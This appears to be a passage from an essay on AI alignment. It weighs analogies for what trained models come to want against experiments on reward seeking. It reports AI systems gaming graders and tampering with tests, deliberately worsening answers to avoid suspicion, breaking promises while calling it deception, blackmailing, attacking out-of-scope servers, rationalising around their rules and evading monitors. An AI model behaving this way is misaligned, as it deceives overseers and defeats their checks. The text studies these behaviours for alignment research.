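Her case fits Turner's account well. The drug acted on her dopamine system, and she came to want an object in the world. She recognised that the want was strange, but she still had it. The case is less encouraging for predicting motives from knowledge of reward. A doctor could have warned her about gambling, since many patients develop that problem, but could hardly have foreseen that she would want vacuum cleaners.

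### Ev and her humans

Byrnes thinks people who replace evolution with lifetime learning have more surprises of this kind to explain. He shares their doubts about the evolution analogy and compares the genome to an engineer's code. But he disagreed with a critic who argued that misalignment looks much less likely once we see that people like ice cream because eating it rewarded them. Byrnes answered with a story in which somebody designs the reward on purpose.

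A demigod called Ev is working on the African savannah 100,000 years ago. She wants to design humans from scratch so that they have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm so they can understand their surroundings, then has to decide what will reward them. She doesn't want them to get injured, so she builds a system that detects injury and makes it painful. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts a sugar detector on the tongue and connects it to reward, adjusted for how hungry they are. She tests the design on the savannah, fixes its faults, and then leaves her humans alone for 100,000 years.

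Ev would be astonished by what they now care about. Byrnes groups her surprises as follows:

- Some people care intensely about things she could never have foreseen in detail, such as walking under ladders, the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo.
- Some dislike the drives she gave them and change them. They take Ozempic to reduce their hunger, or Adderall because they are dissatisfied with how their attention works.
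- New technology gives old drives new outlets. The taste for sugar now leads people to soft drinks and ice cream, and the urge to explore leads them to wander through video games without leaving the house.

In this story, Ev stands for AI programmers, and the 100,000 years stand for a period in which AI systems invent things and act on their own judgement without people knowing or approving the details. Byrnes considers such a period likely. He concedes that, in hindsight, Ev should have foreseen some of what happened. But she chose every drive carefully and understood the learning algorithm completely, which AI developers cannot claim to do.

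The soft drinks are consistent with Pope's argument. People who drink them are still pursuing sweetness, which is what Ev rewarded, so their values have stayed close to their rewards. Ev is surprised because she wanted them to be well nourished and used sweetness as a proxy. If an AI's values also stay close to what was rewarded, that helps developers only if they rewarded the right thing and it remains the right thing after the world changes.

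Ozempic is a harder case for a designer. Someone who takes it understands one of her own drives but doesn't care about preserving it, and she weakens it because it conflicts with other things she wants. An AI could do the same to a drive its developers had added for safety. For example, it might come to see a reluctance to deceive people as an obstacle to its other aims and remove it. Whether it would do so depends on which of its values were stronger. The same is true of people, most of whom never try to rid themselves of their affection for their children.

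In a January 2025 review of the debate, Byrnes explains why the surprises accumulate. People generate ideas, keep those that seem to make sense, and build new ones on top of them. Each invention adds options that their drives were never exposed to, so people cause their own distribution shift. As in Yudkowsky's argument, experience corrects their mistaken beliefs, but not a desire that has stopped serving Ev's purpose. Byrnes finds some reassurance in this account as well as concern, but is mostly pessimistic.

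This failure depends largely on how long Ev stays away. If she had visited every generation, she could have seen the first soft drinks and adjusted the tongue. Byrnes agrees that developers could avoid this kind of failure by repeatedly realigning AI systems, provided the systems' concepts, abilities and ways of thinking stayed basically the same as their supervisors' at every step. He doubts the systems would stay that similar. An AI that works on its own for long periods, or understands things its supervisors do not, puts them in much the same position as Ev.

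### Ends that nobody has experienced

The lifetime comparison also has difficulty with goals that lie far beyond anyone's experience. Wei Dai, arguing against Nora Belrose, gave the example of Nick Bostrom's concern about waste in the far future. Belrose attributed such concerns to culture, and thinks AI developers are much better placed than natural selection to instil distant goals, because they can train a system to imitate the human thinking behind those goals.

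Her answer explains where the idea came from, but not why Bostrom cares about it when most people who hear it do not. Dai suggested that some people may value philosophy and follow its conclusions, whatever they are, though he was unsure what valuing philosophy means. Shard theorists could adopt this suggestion. A child whose teachers praise her for careful argument may come to value it, and years later an argument may persuade her that the far future matters enormously. Every step has a cause within her lifetime, but nobody who knew only which experiences had rewarded her could have foreseen the conclusion, because it depended on which arguments she met and found convincing.

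Oliver Sourbut raised a related problem in the same discussion. Many people care about lineage and legacy, including what will happen to their descendants after they die. He thought social norms might reinforce this concern during a person's life, but he was not sure they were enough to explain it. He also noted that norms are themselves subject to selection, which would bring a kind of evolution back into the explanation.

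Remote goals matter most in AI systems that reason at length about what they should want. Training by imitation could give such a system concern for future people, as Belrose hopes. It could also give the system a habit of following arguments to conclusions its developers would reject.

### What each side expects of a trained AI

Suppose developers train an AI tutor by rewarding it whenever a pupil's test score rises. Pope would expect it to come to care about things that were present when its lessons earned reward, such as pupils who understand and explanations that work. It would know that test scores had produced its reward, but it would not stop teaching to falsify them. If it became far more capable, he would expect it to keep caring about pupils, as the dog lover keeps caring about dogs.

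Turner's essay leads to much the same forecast, in which the AI has a weaker, secondary interest in reward itself. By 2025 he thought reward-seeking was more likely than he had in 2022, partly because language models already understand the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

Christiano objected to the 2022 essay, arguing that training would favour a different tutor. Some actions raise the recorded score without helping the pupil. In those cases, a tutor that understands the grading and chooses whatever it expects to earn reward will score higher than one that tries to teach, so he usually expects gradient descent to select the reward-seeking tutor over time. He also thinks people are weak evidence to the contrary, because their brains do much more than search for reward. He doubts, for example, that learning from reward alone could explain people's fear of death or their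 wish for their children to succeed. If people resist reward because of motives that did not come from such learning, an AI without those motives might not resist it.

Byrnes replied that reward and success at the task go together in a learner's first examples, so the learner may come to want either or both, and it is hard to predict which. An AI tutor that ended up wanting its pupils to succeed might later avoid anything that would turn it into a reward seeker. His story of Ev suggests that even this tutor could surprise its developers. Given enough freedom, it might design tests that pupils loved to pass but learned very little from, and devote itself to those.

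Developers could not tell these tutors apart by their results during ordinary lessons. Pope's tutor and Christiano's would behave differently once they could change a recorded score without teaching anyone. Byrnes's might leave the scores alone and still go wrong later, when it could redesign the lessons and tests.

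## How trained models relate to their training objective

Researchers have begun to build tests that could tell such tutors apart. Some critics of the classical argument think evidence from trained models should now replace analogies altogether.

### The case for dropping analogies

The 2026 LessWrong post that urges people to stop using the evolution argument grants that, in 2005, a broad analogy may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI. It compares this with forecasting deaths in a war, where the average of past wars is a sensible starting point when little is known about the next one, but almost any direct evidence about that war is more informative. Its author thinks trained models now supply direct evidence about AI, even if some of it is poor.

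In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. The chapter that sets out the book's main argument, they note, has about 800 words on two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on trained models. They add that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training data never included, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. The book's supplement does list six kinds of bad conduct, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and his colleagues answer that people do all these things, so the list fits human-like motives better than alien ones.

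Their alternative is partly another analogy. They argue that gradient descent is closer to the way a brain learns, and that someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. This is evidence about people, and it supports Pope's comparison rather than the policy of avoiding comparisons.

Barnett and his colleagues have a stronger argument when they ask for specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares discount a model's friendliness because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and his colleagues reply that one could doubt a coworker's home-made cookies in the same way, since a poisoner might bring cookies too. This is a fair answer to the suggestion of a murderous plot, but the coworker might simply want to seem generous, which would also explain the cookies. One could test this by seeing whether she still brings them when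 nobody will know who did.

Defenders of the evolution analogy say it has been useful, and one of them listed facts about neural networks that it predicts. For example, a network that learns a second task often loses its skill at the first, much as a species in a new environment loses structures it no longer needs. A critic replied that anyone who knows a little about neural networks can do without the analogy, and that fitting it to known facts is weak support. Comparisons about motives could also be fitted to known results, so the table sets out what each one predicts before the experiments are discussed. The column for human evolution uses the strong reading of the classical argument, because the weak reading does not predict how often anything will happen.

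| | Human evolution | Learning within a lifetime | Selective breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of the reward itself | Rare, even in systems that understand it | A secondary interest in most systems, strong in some | Rare if developers can detect it and select against it |
| Pursuit of what developers intend | Rare | Common where reward went along with it | Common for traits that developers can tell from imitations |
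| Behaviour in new situations | Departs from the intention in ways nobody can foresee | Still serves whatever accompanied reward in training | Good across the range that developers tested, uncertain beyond it |

Experiments differ in what they can show. A high score won through a loophole is evidence only of how the model behaves. If the model writes in its reasoning that the user would object, that is evidence that it knows this. To learn about the model's motives, researchers have to change what it believes and see whether its actions change too.

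### Loopholes and hidden tests

The early examples concern only behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions the CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin, and a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. Both systems had learned a proxy, which is consistent with all three comparisons. Neither is likely to have known what its developers wanted, so neither is an example of a system that knew this without caring about it.

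Language models also learn to exploit flaws in their training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games, each with a loophole. One kind of loophole let the model tamper with its reward, and another let it evaluate its own work. Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines self-evaluation in two small models on three tasks. When the grades a model gave its own work determined its reward, the model inflated them without becoming more accurate, especially when summarising text. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, though some overconfidence could remain.

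This resembles a rat with a lever that stimulates its own brain, but a model can learn it without wanting reward. If the reward is simply the grade g that the model writes, the policy-gradient update is

θ ← θ + ηg∇log π(g|s)

Training reinforces behaviour that earns high grades more strongly than behaviour that earns low ones, regardless of the quality of the work. It will therefore favour high grades even in a network that has no representation of reward, so the result is evidence only about behaviour.

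More capable models show signs of knowing that they are cheating. In informal tests of five models in 2025, OpenAI's o3 exploited loopholes by far the most, and often did so after being told not to. Højmark and colleagues describe two later cases. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions during a test, to extract information about tests it was not supposed to see. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In the other case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worsened solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

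A model that spoils its own answer to avoid suspicion has some idea of how the people in charge would react. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites another such case, in which OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

These incidents are evidence that a capable model may understand what its developers intend and still not do it. But investigators report incidents because they are striking, so the reports are poor evidence of how often models behave this way. The models' motives are also uncertain. Turner distinguishes finding an unintended way to earn a high score from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, and he thinks almost all reported reward hacking is of the first kind. When Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting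 its own reward function, the model did so in far fewer than one per cent of trials. One commenter suggested that o3 wants to "solve the task", but that its notion of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant. If so, o3 would tamper with a test file but would not try to seize the reward signal.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that wants its grader's approval and a model that wants to do what its developers intend will act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, separated the two motives by changing models' beliefs:

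1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, describing a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority might be users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. They generated a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of a model on each set. The documents described what each authority preferred and never how an AI behaved, so there was no conduct for the model to imitate.
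4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

An earlier version of the method failed because it described only one authority at a time. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Describing two authorities that disagree prevents this kind of inference.

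The most telling experiment used checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run for o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its coding task without it. One set of documents stated that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second set swapped the two preferences.

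| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

For their main experiments, Højmark and colleagues compare such rates on a logarithmic scale, which keeps differences comparable when a rate is close to 0 or 1:

Δ = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

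Here R₁ and R₂ are the rates in the two conditions. The percentages for broken promises give a Δ of about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, and that those tests would fail if it kept its word. It then made the promise and broke it, calling this "explicit deception" in its reasoning. The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. But learning that the grader valued honesty made it keep its word nearly every time, even though the leadership in the same documents preferred finished tasks.

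Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify a report. They also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during the run relative to that of users, the leadership or European law. The balance among those three changed much less. The grader's growth was clear on some tasks but doubtful on others.

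To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in most tests, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers also examined two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On a simple choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents had not mentioned the exploits these models used, so the models had apparently learned something more general than a few tricks.

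This is evidence of motive because the two copies held different beliefs about the authorities, and their actions followed what they believed the grader wanted. The evidence comes from one company's training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the o3 checkpoints lacked the safety training that developers normally add. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not measure.

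Other evidence comes from models' internal representations. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests that the model had been using it to score well. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes a representation that exists before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers rewarded and punished models in a maze with no emotional content, and extracted the pattern of activity that went with each. Adding the punishment pattern to a model during unrelated tasks made it describe itself negatively, doubt itself and refuse requests.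 Models therefore seem to have an estimate of how well they are doing that reinforcement learning can draw on, though having this estimate does not mean that they want to raise it.

Turner's test, a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward, requires more than sensitivity to a grader. In the promise experiment, the model earned the grader's approval by finishing the task, so it never faced that choice. An example the researchers chose by hand comes closer. A user asked the late checkpoint for an odd number, but data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the request. In tests designed to reveal such behaviour, two checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts. In 2025 Turner set a threshold of 70 per cent across varied tasks, and he also required the system to try to influence the reward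 signal itself. By his standard, nobody has yet shown that ordinary training produces a system that pursues reward.

### How describing a hack changes what a model learns

Training can also produce motives that nobody rewarded. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on flawed coding tasks then behaved badly elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. They also reported that when the instructions during training described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but mostly did not become worse in other ways.

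Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that a correct solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code, and its instructions hinted at both methods. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so in nearly every answer by the end of training.

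The researchers then averaged ten measures of bad conduct. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the company to expand its AI programme. The five runs that learned to cheat under ordinary instructions scored from 0.25 to 0.36, clearly higher on average than runs that never learned to cheat. Models told that passing the tests was the only goal and that cheating was fine cheated just as much, but their bad conduct scores were about the same as those of models that had never cheated.

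The two conditions had the same reward function and the same available cheats, but described what the model was doing differently. This favours the lifetime comparison, in which reward strengthens the thoughts that led to an action. Passing a test with a trick one regards as forbidden may reinforce a willingness to break rules, while passing it with a trick the instructions permit may reinforce obedience. Natural selection has no similar effect, because it depends on how many offspring an animal leaves, not on how the animal understands its behaviour. But changing the description may not always work. Jose and Stastny note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

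The result also shows the limits of forecasting a model's behavior from reward alone. Nobody rewarded blackmail, and a developer who looked only at the scoring program would have had no reason to expect more of it. Jose and Stastny attribute the spread to an association between cheating and general misconduct that the model had presumably learned in pretraining. If they are right, the outcome depended on both the reward and what the model had already learned from human text. That makes the outcome less mysterious than the strong reading would suggest, but to predict such outcomes, developers would have to know which associations their model holds.

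Researchers cannot tell how a model will behave simply by asking its opinion of reward hacking. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent harm from reward hacking by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented the practice as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably, defended this opinion in debate and approved of its own cheating. After the same reinforcement learning, however, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for bad conduct, worse than models that had never seen the documents.

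Training on documents created a new association more easily than it removed an old one. Another set of documents claimed that AI systems that hack rewards judge actions by their consequences, and a model trained on them gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny used one model and little document training by the standards of AI companies, so stronger training might succeed where theirs failed. But the experiment shows that a model can state a belief convincingly and still learn from reward as if it did not hold that belief.

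### When reward works against a model's rules

AI companies often train a model on a written statement of the character they want it to have, sometimes called a constitution. Khursheed and colleagues asked whether such a character survives if later training rewards the opposite. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, a constitution with five rules, which were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. They included the last two because the original model had no such preferences, so they could easily see whether training had worked. The model learned the rules from documents, example answers and reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether it followed them.

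The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, but only when the request was written as a mathematics problem. After 60 steps of training, the original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to such requests rose from 8 to 82 per cent. Models with a constitution had reached 60 per cent by then, and after 120 steps their rate was close to the original model's. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65 per cent.

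The models could still recall their rules, but before 92 per cent of their harmful answers they argued that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model argued this way before only 34 per cent of its harmful answers. Reminding the models of their constitution did not bring the refusals back.

This is good evidence that a model can know what its developers want and fail to act on it. The motive is less clear. A model that didn't care about the rule would have no obvious reason to argue with it, so the excuses may be a remnant of concern, as they often are in people. But training rewarded the harmful answers and did not directly reward the reasoning, so the excuses may be a habit of mentioning the constitution that no longer affects the decision.

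In another experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on coding tasks. On problems that could be solved only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the models with a constitution also learned to cheat. Mixing in questions about the rules, with a reward for following them, did not reduce the cheating. On some harder coding tasks, AI monitors caught fewer cheats by the models with a constitution than by the original model, apparently because the models with a constitution cheated on tasks where cheating was more difficult to spot.

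The character persisted more in behaviour unlike what training had rewarded. Even after learning to cheat at coding problems, the models with a constitution exploited the grading on short writing tasks about half as often as the original model. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more on an honesty test, while the models with a constitution hardly changed. Their preference in cheese mostly survived both kinds of training, but their preference for America often faded.

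These results fit the breeding comparison fairly well. Breeders who reward the wrong trait get it, whatever they selected for earlier, and traits that the new selection doesn't act on can persist. The results fit less well with the expectation that a model will protect its early values, as people do when they avoid addictive drugs. The models with a constitution had the relevant values and the ability to reason, but training still changed their behaviour. However, they could not choose their training, and the researchers rewarded bad behaviour far more consistently than a company would by accident.

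### Do score-seeking models count against the analogies?

Neither human evolution nor human upbringing led researchers to expect that a learner would usually adopt the training objective as its main goal. A model is at least partly pursuing that objective if it is honest when it thinks the grader rewards honesty but breaks promises when it thinks the grader rewards finished tasks.

This is evidence against the first prediction in the classical argument's column. People understand fitness and do not pursue it, whereas these checkpoints understood what a grader was and gave more weight to the grader's preferences as training went on. The missing-concept argument explains the difference, since a language model has been trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning starts. Højmark and colleagues add that following the grader earns high scores in many different tasks,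 so longer training gives a model more chances to find this strategy.

The lifetime comparison is more accurate, though partly because its prediction was loose. Many of the mice that could stimulate their own dopamine neurons came to prefer this to food, and Turner had allowed for some interest in reward. Kimi K2.5's shift of 15 percentage points fits a secondary interest, but the late o3 checkpoint's 87 and 9 per cent look like a dominant one, at least in that test. Christiano's forecast that training would favour reward seekers was the closest. He based it on which systems would score best rather than on a precedent from nature.

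Nobody was selecting for honesty in the o3 run, so it is not a fair trial of selective breeding. It does illustrate one problem with the method, which is that a model can imitate the trait being selected for. A model that tries to satisfy the grader will pass any test of good character that it recognises as a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues collected, the model chose users over the grader because it thought graders would reward that answer.

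The second row of the table matters more to developers, and the evidence there is less favorable to the optimists. The checkpoint that broke its promise remembered that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Claude Mythos expected people to be suspicious of a perfect score. Both models knew their developers' intention without caring enough about it, but that intention is not their training objective. Contraception is a precedent for this only in Byrnes's version of the analogy, where fitness stands for what developers intend.

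A model that pursues its score is easier to manage than one with goals unrelated to its training, as long as a competent grader is present, because developers can change the reward and expect the model to follow. Without a grader, such a model has no clear target, and with a poor one it will aim at what looks right to the grader. Retraining may not help, because if developers penalise a misbehaviour, the model may learn only that graders check for it.

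Another possibility is that the models do not value the score at all. A model with some other goal could seek high scores because it expects developers to alter a model that scores badly. That would still be the classical case, since its real goal would not be the training objective. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both kinds of model as reward-seeking, because both will do what they think the grader wants while it is watching. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that people who first read o3's reasoning from the end of its capabilities training often thought the model merely wanted reward in the current task, and found this less worrying, but its own verdict is "we can't tell what it is".
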